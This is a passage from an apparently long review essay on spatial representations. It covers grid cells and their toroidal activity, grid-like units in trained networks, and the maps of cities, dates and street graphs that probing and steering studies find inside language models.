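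There is good evidence that animals use grid cells in this way. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which removing a type of receptor from mice disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

### The torus in recordings

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) used persistent homology, which needs no coordinates, to find the torus in recordings of hundreds of grid cells. Each cell kept its position on the torus across environments and during sleep. Since a sleeping animal isn't exploring a room, this suggests that the connections between the cells maintain the torus. Place cells, by contrast, often reorganise at random between environments, according to *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping* (2025).

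*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports the torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. These mice move along only one dimension, so their movements alone can't supply the second. But the firing is also rhythmic. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) concludes from recordings and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear.

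Two theoretical papers argue that path integration requires a torus. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells*, start from the rule that two steps in either order must have the same effect as their sum:

$$F_{a+b} = F_a F_b = F_b F_a$$

where *F*ₐ is the change in activity that a step *a* produces. If these changes form a connected and compact group, a theorem about Lie groups says that the group must be a torus. "Compact" means bounded and with no missing limit points. Xu, Gao and colleagues infer compactness from the fact that firing rates are bounded, but this isn't quite enough. A cell that fires at the rate tanh(*x*) has a bounded rate and allows a consistent update for every step, yet its activity never comes back round. What makes this code useless in practice is that steps far from the origin hardly change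 the rate, so the slightest noise would hide them.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, add a second argument, which uses distances instead of steps. They assume that the surface formed by the activity is flat, finite and without edges. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem links its curvature *K* to a number χ that depends only on its topology:

$$\int K \, dA = 2\pi\chi$$

Flatness means *K* = 0, so χ = 0. Only the torus and the Klein bottle have this value, and on a Klein bottle left and right would not stay distinct. The argument depends on the assumption of no edges, since an ordinary floor plan is also flat and finite. Xu, Song and colleagues make clear that this assumption is about the code and not the room.

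### Do grid cells measure distance?

Neuroscientists have often described grid cells as the brain's metric for space. The most precise version of this idea is *conformal isometry*, which requires that short steps of equal length change grid-cell activity by the same amount in whatever direction they are taken and, in its strictest form, wherever they start.

A standard idealisation, which *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) uses, treats a grid cell's firing as the sum of three plane waves at 60 degrees to one another. For a module with every possible shift, the squared distance between the activity vectors of two places a step δ apart is then proportional to

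$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \big(1 - \cos(\mathbf{k}_j \cdot \delta)\big)$$

where **k**ⱼ is the direction and frequency of wave *j*. For very short steps this equals ¾*k*²‖δ‖² in every direction, as conformal isometry requires. But a square lattice, made from two waves at right angles, passes the same test. The difference appears with longer steps. When a step is a quarter of a wavelength long, the distance in the square code varies by about 5% with direction, against 0.1% in the hexagonal code. This is a reason to expect hexagons from a system that needs to measure short distances evenly.

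Xu, Gao and colleagues trained recurrent networks to give steps of equal length equal effects in all directions. Hexagons emerged, but they write that they could not prove that this training must produce them. Xu, Song and colleagues built a network of 32 units whose activity had to lie on a torus, and trained it to preserve local distances. Hexagons appeared only when the torus had an intermediate size in the space of activities. The units had diffuse fields when the torus was small and square-like patterns when it was large.

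Even a perfect hexagonal code measures distance only over a short range. Dasbehera, Dogra and Redman (2026), in *Distance by de-correlation*, put the limit at half a grid spacing, or up to about a metre. Beyond that, the activity of a module starts to resemble the starting point again. Adding modules makes positions unique but doesn't put the distances in order. Take the modules with spacings of 30 and 40 centimetres, and represent each phase as a point on a circle of radius 1:

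| Distance from the start (cm) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between activity vectors | 1.26 | 2.24 | 2.65 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 2.00 |

Grid-cell activity can make a place 30 centimetres away look closer than one 10 centimetres away. *Not a global map, but a local hash* (2025) uses models and recordings from mice and rats to argue that this scrambling is useful. In computing, a hash function gives inputs short labels that are easy to tell apart, even when the inputs are similar. Grid cells might do this for places, which could help the hippocampus avoid confusing similar memories.

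However, this argument concerns straight-line distances between activity vectors. The two phases still determine the position up to 120 centimetres, so a nonlinear readout can recover the distance. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (2015) gives an algorithm for computing the displacement between two places from their grid codes, along with several ways neurons could carry it out. It is unknown whether the brain does anything similar. Dasbehera and colleagues point out that some downstream regions receive input from only a minority of the modules.

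Dasbehera and colleagues suggest a simpler way to read long distances, using small differences in spacing between cells of the same module. If the average spacing is 85 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, the positions of fields that start out aligned will have a standard deviation of 25 centimetres after five repeats. The cells' combined activity therefore resembles the starting pattern a little less with each repeat, and the amount of resemblance lost indicates the distance travelled. In recordings of mice that ran more than a hundred metres along a virtual track, resemblance tended to fall with distance, but the trend was noisy and sometimes reversed. From simulations, they estimate that this method could work for up to several metres.

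### When the grid bends

A different objection is that real grids are often irregular. Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023), in *Are grid cells used for navigation?*, collect the evidence:

- In a trapezoidal box, the lattice is distorted, especially at the narrow end.
- In a maze of separate compartments, it breaks into similar local patterns, one for each compartment that looks alike.
- Fields move towards food and shelter.
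- On a vertical wall, more than 60% of cells that had clear grids on the floor lose them.
- In bats flying through a room, neighbouring fields keep a typical distance from each other but form no lattice.

The pattern also drifts the longer the animal goes without touching a wall, so the activity at one place depends on the route taken to get there. Ginosar and colleagues conclude that grid cells can't be a global metric for physical space. They think the cells may measure distances only near known landmarks, or in a subjective space where important areas take up more room.

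Some of these distortions lessen with experience. Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, recorded grid cells in rats foraging in two connected compartments. At first each compartment had its own pattern, but the patterns gradually merged into one that covered both. Ginosar and colleagues reply that such changes take hours to weeks, and that in another experiment the grid stayed distorted where a wall had been. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that the internal grid may be perfectly regular even when the recorded one bends, because walls and rewards could shift the animal's estimate of its position without distorting the metric.

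A lattice can bend without changing its topology. Xu, Song and colleagues note that Gardner and colleagues' recordings are consistent with this, since the torus persisted when the firing fields were distorted. They propose testing this directly by applying persistent homology to recordings from deformed rooms. If the torus survives, the cells have kept their relations to one another, but the animal may still misjudge distances.

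### Grid-like units in trained networks

If path integration favours grid cells, an artificial network trained for path integration might develop them too. In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to report their coordinates after a series of movements. Some units developed grid-like patterns, though often square, and others fired in parallel bands. That year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind also reported grid-like units in a larger agent trained to navigate. Critics later argued that those patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

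Unlike the networks that learned from camera images alone, these networks had the true position in their training. Their encoding of position is therefore unsurprising, and the interesting result is the form of the code.

In 2019, Ben Sorscher and colleagues obtained much cleaner hexagons by training networks to reproduce artificial place cells. Each of these cells had a ring of inhibition around its field, made by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete objected in 2022 that grid-like units depended on such design choices and did not follow from path integration alone.

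A calculation shows how much this choice can matter. Let the narrow and wide bumps be Gaussians with equal volume and widths σ₁ and σ₂. Their difference contains most of a spatial frequency *k* given by

$$k^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}$$

If σ₁ is 12 centimetres and σ₂ is 24, the wavelength is 78 centimetres, and a hexagonal lattice built from these waves has a spacing of 91 centimetres. The designer therefore largely sets the grid's spacing in advance by choosing σ₁ and σ₂. A plain Gaussian's strongest frequency is zero, so it gives no finite wavelength.

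Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and further replies followed. Dorrell and Whittington think the need for particular parameters is not a fatal objection, because the brain could use those parameters. They consider the inhibitory rings a more serious problem, since real place cells fit a plain Gaussian better, and many targets that are more realistic don't produce grids.

Later networks were trained without these targets. In 2023, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others trained one that developed several modules of grid cells. Its training objective rewarded conformal isometry and different activity at different places. Hexagons therefore don't require artificial place cells, but we can't use this network to determine whether path integration produces a metric, because the objective explicitly rewarded one.

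Dorrell and Whittington find a more consistent pattern across the literature. Models that only need to encode position efficiently can produce hexagons, but the lattices of different cells are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to one another. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. The models produce several modules only if the training objective rewards codes that need a nonlinear readout. If there are more neurons than places to distinguish, ordinary place cells are the best solution in every case.

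In Xu, Song and colleagues' theory, the task determines the topology of the code, which is a torus, while the firing patterns of single cells, such as hexagonal grids, depend on further details. Studies of how trained networks add up movements to track position, known as path integration, fit this theory quite well. Dorrell and Whittington report that band-like units do the path integration in standard recurrent networks, and that the networks can still track position without the grid-like units. The band-like units track movement along two directions separately, with a ring of activity for each, and two independent rings together form a torus.

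The brain seems to use a different mechanism. Some grid cells fire only when the animal is also facing a particular direction. In the leading model of path integration, these cells move the activity across the torus by exciting cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from spike timing match this arrangement, and that no network trained on the task has yet developed it.

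## Maps of cities and dates in models trained on text

A language model's training text shows which places people tend to mention together, though it gives the model no movements to add up and nothing that changes gradually from one place to the next. For example, a text that mentions Lyon is more likely to mention Marseille than Osaka. Researchers knew well before large language models that these patterns reflect geography. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan approximately recovered the relative locations of cities from the statistics of word use. Three years later, Louwerse and Nick Benesh extended this to fictional places by recovering the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

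### Coordinates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark considered this earlier evidence weak because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities. In 2023 they ran six much longer lists of names through the Llama-2 models and fitted ridge probes to predict location or date. They first held out names at random, then whole blocks, such as a country or a century. For each name in a held-out block, they counted how many other names the probe placed closer to that name's true location than it placed the name itself. The table gives this count as a share, which would be 0.5 by chance, along with *R*² for the largest model.

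| List | Names | *R*², random names held out | Share closer, random names held out | Share closer, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 (country) |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 (century) |
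| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 (decade) |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 (year) |

Scores rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly helped (0.93 instead of 0.91 for the world). Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

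Leaving a whole block of dates out of the probe's training data barely changes its error. Leaving out a country more than doubles the error, and in New York the probe does little better than chance on a borough it was not trained on. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the held-out countries, they found that the probe tended to put them in the right direction but not in the right place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned geography in its own coordinates and that the probe memorises the conversion to latitude and longitude. They conceded that a hierarchy of features marking which region and country a place belongs to could produce the same pattern.

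Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, order texts without fitting a probe. They take commercial embedding models' vectors for a few early and a few late texts, such as American presidents' State of the Union addresses, and subtract one group from the other. Ranking the remaining texts along the resulting direction gives a fairly accurate chronological order, and the method also recovers some geographic order. The examples at the two ends still provide a little supervision, but far less than thousands of known coordinates would.

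### How word counts make a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why learning from text arranges months or cities by position in *word embeddings*. These much simpler models give each word one fixed vector and learn only from *co-occurrence statistics*, meaning how often pairs of words appear near each other.

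Let *P*ᵢ be the frequency of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the frequency with which words *i* and *j* appear near each other (within 16 words, in their experiments). If words were scattered independently, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The excess over chance is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

A pair that co-occurs at twice the chance rate gets 0.67, and one that co-occurs at half the chance rate gets −0.67. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec, a widely used embedding method, approximately finds the vectors whose dot products best match these numbers in the available dimensions.

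The main assumption is that, for words on a common scale such as the calendar, co-occurrence depends only on the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between them:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, \tilde{C}(d_{ij}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad M_{ij} = C(d_{ij})$$

Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both words by the same amount doesn't change how strongly they are associated. For example, March and May are as strongly associated as September and November.

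Four seasons are enough to see the consequence. Suppose *M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Then *M* has these eigenvectors, patterns that multiplication by *M* only rescales:

| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Scale factor λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Yearly wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Yearly wave, one season later | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
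| Half-yearly wave | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Each pattern supplies one coordinate of the embedding, with a size proportional to √λ. The constant pattern gives all the seasons the same value, so it doesn't affect the shape. The two yearly waves put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order. The half-yearly wave is weaker and lifts spring and autumn a little above summer and winter. With twelve months, the square becomes a circle, which the half-yearly wave bends into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find this saddle, which they compare to a Pringle, in their month vectors.

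Their main proposition covers any number *n* of evenly spaced words on a scale that wraps around. If the embedding has enough dimensions, then apart from the constant (and, for even *n*, a slightly different factor on the fastest wave),

$$w_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\,\Big[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos k_1x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin k_1x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos k_2x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin k_2x_i,\ \dots\Big]$$

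where *x*ᵢ is the word's position, the *k*'s are the frequencies that fit a whole number of times around the loop, and each λ is the strength of that frequency in *C* (its Fourier coefficient). The proof uses the fact that shifting a wave gives a wave of the same frequency, so a matrix that depends only on distance can't mix waves of different frequencies.

In Wikipedia, the excess co-occurrence of two months or two years falls off roughly exponentially with the interval *d* between them, as *e*^(−*d*/σ), where σ is a decay length. The variance λ of a wave with wavenumber *k* is therefore proportional to 1/(1 + σ²*k*²), so slow waves dominate. If σ is three months, the half-yearly wave has about a third of the variance of the yearly one. Historical years don't wrap around as months do, so their waves don't fit a whole number of times into the range of years. The two slowest waves trace an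 open loop, and the faster ones add ripples to it.

Karkada and colleagues checked these predictions on word embeddings they trained on 3.4 million Wikipedia articles and on the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. The circle of months and the curve of years from 1700 to 2020 appear in both. Departures from the theory often have clear causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them in such detail that those years are not interchangeable with others. "May" lies off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, so its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar.

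The evidence for geography is weaker. States don't lie on an evenly spaced grid, so the researchers computed the predicted patterns numerically, and they picked the decay length by eye. For the 48 contiguous states, the strongest patterns in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma vary slowly across the map, much as predicted. In Gemma, though, the researchers left out the strongest pattern because it only marked states whose names have two tokens, like New York.

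### Good coordinates, poor distances

A linear probe works because it can add up these waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains when the probe uses only the *r* strongest components. In a plane, halving this bound takes about four times as many components.

Suppose towns are spread evenly along a straight road of 1,000 kilometres, with a decay length σ of 100 kilometres. The strongest component alone predicts a town's position with an *R*² of 0.83, and the first six together reach 0.98, which is an excellent map by the usual standard.

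The distances between the vectors are a different matter. Each vector's dot product with itself is *C*(0) = 1, so

$$\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2 = C(0) + C(0) - 2C(d) \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(d) = \sqrt{2\,(1 - e^{-d/\sigma})}$$

| Distance along the road | 10 km (0.1σ) | 100 km (σ) | 500 km (5σ) | 1,000 km (10σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between vectors | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Beyond a few decay lengths, all towns look equally far away. Short distances are distorted too. For very small *d* the formula is close to √(2*d*/σ), so a town four times as far away is only twice as far in the embedding. The theorem of Modell and colleagues, that distances *along* a curved code can be proportional to distances in the world, doesn't help here. It needs similarity to vary smoothly with squared distance, and the exponential has a sharp peak at zero. (For evenly spaced words such as years,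 hopping from each one to the next still gives equal steps.)

Even so, *D* always increases with *d*, so every town keeps the same nearest neighbours in the same order. The stretched plane did the opposite, keeping straight lines but sometimes making the farther of two chargers appear nearer. An agent using the exponential code would always pick the nearer charger, but it would make errors when adding up the legs of a route. Ten legs of 10 kilometres add up to 4.4, while a single leg of 100 kilometres counts as 1.12.

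A linear probe misses all this, but predicting the road's vectors from position reveals it, because position linearly explains only 17% of their variance. A plot of the two strongest components can also mislead, because the road bends into a horseshoe whose ends are closer to each other (0.49) than to the middle (0.89).

These figures hold only if the embedding keeps all the waves and the decay is exactly exponential. Real co-occurrence matrices also have about as many negative λ's as positive ones, and the embedding treats both as positive, which changes *C*. But distances in the embedding still level off whenever *C* does. Los Angeles is more than three times as far from New York as Chicago is, but with the decay length that Karkada and colleagues chose for American states, it is only 1.4 times as far in the embedding.

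The levelling-off also affects tests on held-out regions. The weights of a ridge probe are a combination of the vectors used to fit it, so its prediction for a new town depends on how similar that town's vector is to those. A lightly penalised probe fitted on the first 800 kilometres of the road places a town at 850 kilometres at about 643, and a town at 1,000 kilometres at about 454. Both predictions are on the correct side of the fitted stretch's midpoint but far too close to it, much like the predictions for the held-out countries. Yet every part of this road follows the same rule, and no town has a country label. Failure on a held-out region therefore shows that a representation is not an affine map, but not that the model has only sorted places into groups.

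### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues simulated deleting every sentence that mentions two months together, by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the removed statistics.

The information comes from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears near both December and January, and "beach" near both July and August. Suppose each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time of year *t*ᵢ and appears at time *t* with probability

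$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where *g* is highest at zero. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ. So translation symmetry no longer has to be an assumption. The strength of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only the 144 entries for pairs of months. With enough seasonal words, the strongest patterns hardly change.

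The limited number of dimensions is essential for recovering the order of the months. With only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embedding can keep only the strongest patterns, and these put the months back in order. An embedding with one dimension per word would have room to record the deleted entries as they are.

A smaller test supports this account. Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with the months' own co-occurrences removed, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. They suggest that geography works the same way. If so, a model could place two towns correctly without having read about both in the same passage. But they ran the deletion test only on months.

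### One world, seven kinds of question

In this theory, all the geometry comes from which words appear together. Park's small networks show that this is not the only source. He drew the cities in each training question at random from 5,075, so neighbouring cities appeared together no more often than distant ones. Their positions affected only the answers. There were seven kinds of question:

- the distance between two cities
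- the compass direction from one to another
- the angle between three cities
- the area of the triangle they form
- the perimeter of a polygon of cities
- whether a city lies inside the outline of several others
- whether the lines between two pairs of cities cross

Networks trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities in very different ways. The threads that came from distance questions are the most surprising, because distances completely determine the map of the cities, apart from a rotation or reflection. Yet the network could answer well without laying out that map in its activations.

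Training on more kinds of question made the networks more alike. Park used CKA to measure the similarity between networks that had no kind of question in common. Pairs that had each learned a single kind scored as low as 0.48, whereas the average was about 0.85 for networks that had learned two or three kinds each. Every network trained on the same number of examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. In a network trained on all seven kinds, a recognisable map of the world appeared along the main directions of variation, without a probe.

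This bears on the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that different models converge on a shared representation of the world. One reason they gave is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Park calls his result partial evidence for this mechanism, since all his networks had the same architecture. His tasks also all involved the same coordinates, while the tasks implicit in ordinary text have much less in common.

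Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, and continued training the seven-task network on questions about them. If the network used one map for every task, it should learn where a new city is from one kind of question and then be able to answer the others. Training on angle questions improved answers to every other kind, but training on distance questions improved only answers about distance. When Park trained on two kinds at once and one of them was distance, the network usually did worse than when it trained on the better of the two alone. After such training, a probe fitted on the old cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as after training without distance questions.

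A network that had Atlantis in its training data from the start mapped it as accurately as any other region, so Atlantis was not inherently hard to place. A network can therefore have a good map and still learn facts about a new city without adding the city to that map. Park did not find out why distance questions have this effect. A network twice as wide behaved the same way.

### Memorising a graph edge by edge

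In the experiments described so far, the training data contain information about distant pairs, through either co-occurrence or the answers to questions. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, use a graph as the world and train their networks only on its edges, given as pairs of connected nodes.

A network can memorise edges in two ways. In *associative memory*, each node has an arbitrary vector Φ, and a separate matrix *W* works as a lookup table. In *geometric memory*, the arrangement of the vectors themselves contains the connections. In the simplest case, the score for node *v* following node *u* is

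$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

Both can reproduce every edge, but only the second also reveals how close two unconnected nodes are.

The main test by Noroozizadeh and colleagues uses a star-shaped graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. Given the last node of a path, the network has to name the first node after the centre. If it stored the edges as a lookup table, it would have to chain up to ten lookups without feedback on the intermediate steps, which should be extremely hard to learn. They trained networks on all the edges and on the correct first nodes for three quarters of the paths, then tested them on the rest. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy was far above chance and in some cases perfect. The first and last nodes of a path had similar vectors, so the network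 could choose the neighbour of the centre that was most similar to the last node.

The researchers then rule out the obvious explanations for the geometry:

- The path questions did not cause it, because it also appears in networks trained only on edges.
- The networks did not lack room for a lookup table. With the node vectors frozen at random values, the same architectures memorised the same small graphs.
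- The lookup table is not harder to find. In a small, wide network it formed within two steps of training, and the geometry took about a hundred.
- The geometry is not much more compact. For sparse graphs such as stars and rings, a lookup table is at most twice as complex.

These results don't fit well with the idea that networks form maps because maps are the simplest solution. Zhang and colleagues' argument for simplicity relied on many tasks sharing one representation, but here a single task was enough to produce a map.

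Noroozizadeh and colleagues make more progress with a two-layer model that cannot store a lookup table. During training, its vectors converge to a few of the graph's strongest patterns, even when they have many more dimensions than the graph has nodes and nothing in training explicitly favours a compact solution. On a ring, these patterns are the same slow waves as for the months. Why deeper networks should also learn them is still an open question. The geometry in transformers was less tidy, perhaps because it was mixed with some associative memory.

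A ring of twelve nodes shows how much the map depends on dropping the weaker patterns. Suppose each node's vector has a dot product of 2 with itself, 1 with its two neighbours and 0 with all the others. These vectors store the edges exactly, but neighbours are 1.41 apart and all other pairs are 2 apart, so the distance between two nodes that aren't neighbours doesn't show how far apart they are on the ring. If we keep only the slowest pair of waves, the nodes form a circle, and opposite nodes are 3.9 times as far apart as neighbours. The months formed a circle again in the same way, because there wasn't room for every pattern.

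### Word associations or a world model?

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence against the view that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a full model of how the world changes. Whether their probes support even this conclusion depends on how well locations and dates can be predicted from superficial statistics alone.

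Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured this on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. He replaced Llama-2's activations with the average of the fixed vectors for the words in each name, and kept the same kind of probe. He also tried vectors trained on Wikipedia that each represented one specific place, so that it was clear which place a name referred to.

| Representation | *R*² for latitude / longitude | Typical (median) error |
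|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia vectors for specific places | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, smallest model | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Some of what these probes pick up has little to do with location itself. The vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", presumably because American spelling is most common in texts about the west of the map. Together, such associations let a probe sort places roughly by region.

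The deflationary reading is that Llama-2 does the same thing with richer associations, and is much like the imaginary model with one feature per country. Barenholtz points out that putting every place at its country's average coordinates gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. Within countries, the Llama-2 probe orders places poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When he held out a whole continent, every representation did worse than always guessing the average coordinates of the held-out places.

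These numbers show the limits of *R*² more convincingly than they show the limits of Llama-2. If 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, ordering places correctly within a country barely improves a probe's fit, so the probe may make little use of the model's information about that order. Barenholtz's data suggest that the model has a fair amount of this information. After he removed everything that the country could linearly predict, a new probe had an *R*² of at most 0.01, yet within countries its predictions correlated at 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude. These figures are consistent, since 0.55² of the remaining 4% is about 1%. The American list provides further evidence, because a probe on the same small Llama-2 model reaches an *R*² of 0.80 with all the places in one country, although state membership could account for much of that. The road example, which had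 no countries, would also lead us to expect the failure on held-out continents.

A more basic reply is that word associations can themselves contain a map. If the theory of Karkada and colleagues is right, these associations reflect geography because people write about places according to where they are, and an embedding that compresses the associations recovers that geography. Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding can't establish that language models have world models, which seems right. The results support the weaker claim that text-trained models represent roughly where places are and which ones are near each other. They give no reason to expect the distances to be to scale, and the co-occurrence theory is grounds for doubting that they are.

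A fairer test than holding out continents would compare pairs of towns that are equally far apart, some within one country and some across a border. If the model mainly represents countries, the vectors of the cross-border pairs should be clearly farther apart, whereas the border should make no difference if co-occurrence depends only on distance. Borders probably have some effect because languages and institutions differ across them, so it would be useful to measure how many extra kilometres between towns in the same country would separate their vectors as much as a border does.

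## Having a map and navigating by it

A network can contain an accurate map that makes no difference to its output. Suppose moving a town north changes its activation vector by *v*, and the rest of the network multiplies activations by a matrix *W* for which *Wv* = 0. A probe can read the town's latitude, but the network's output stays the same however far north the town is.

Causal interventions can show that a network doesn't use a map it encodes, but they can mislead. A large enough edit damages any network's performance, whatever the edited directions encode, and an edit with no effect may have missed the directions the network uses. The test is convincing when researchers predict the specific new answer the edit should produce and compare its effect with that of random edits of the same size.

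### Moving a city

Gurnee and Tegmark's maps prompted a test of this kind within months. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) used two smaller language models, including the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They fitted a probe for location, then changed each city's activations in small steps to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the true location.

They first trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Editing a middle layer to move a city towards its true location made the classifier more accurate, moving it away made the classifier less accurate, and adding random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and Japan's fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Because the classifier is itself a second probe, the experiment shows that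 geography in the middle layers affects geography in the last one, but not whether the model uses it.

Their other experiment tested GPT-Neo's own predictions by having it complete sentences saying which country a city is in. Edits towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help. The large drop is ambiguous because eighty steps of increasing a probe's error may have pushed the activations far outside their normal range, and the paper reports no random edits for comparison in this experiment.

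*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) predicts the specific wrong answers a language model will give when its activations are replaced with those for a different spatial state. When the researchers made this replacement, the model's answers shifted towards the path that would follow from the new state. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and almost absent in the final layers. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on orientation tasks by 29%, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

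A model can also use a layout for one purpose and not for another. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models long sequences of arbitrary words, generated by a random walk over a hidden grid or similar structure. With enough context, the models' activations came to reflect the structure's layout, but the models often couldn't use it flexibly. In one test, an instruction was placed between the walk and the point where the model had to continue it.

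### Along the curve or across it

Moving an activation in a straight line assumes that the points in between also represent something. In the half-circle code for a corridor, the two ends lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0, 0), which is equally far from the codes of all five positions, so a later layer can't decode the agent's position from distance. The midpoint of the arc is (0, 1), the code for the middle of the corridor.

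*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares editing a model's activations along a curve with editing them along a straight line. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer. They then replaced the model's activation with points from each path. Going from Monday to Thursday along the curve, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, while along the straight line it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. Across four such tasks, the curve kept the outputs on average 2.8 times closer to the model's unedited outputs than the straight line did.

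They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth series of answers. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the activations they found, compared with 42% for a straight path.

The example closest to a map was a 5 by 5 grid of arbitrary words, which the model learned from a random walk in its prompt. Editing along one direction of the fitted surface moved the predicted position along one axis of the grid and barely affected the other. This is good evidence that the model uses the layout to continue the walk. However, the standard setup edits layer 28 of 32, which is so close to the output that we should expect some match between activations and answers.

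They also trained a small network to predict video of a car in a valley. Distances along its curve of activations had a correlation of 0.99 with distances in "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But they calculated this behaviour from the distances between the activations and the average activation for each position, so much of the agreement comes from the method itself. The predicted images are better evidence. When the activations moved along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, but when they moved in a straight line, it blurred and then jumped to its destination.

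### A street map that could not exist

The most detailed argument about whether a network uses a map is in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, which studies taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and then only the moves, such as N, NE, E. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next move on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy"), and random walks.

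The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all the next moves they rated most likely were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest.

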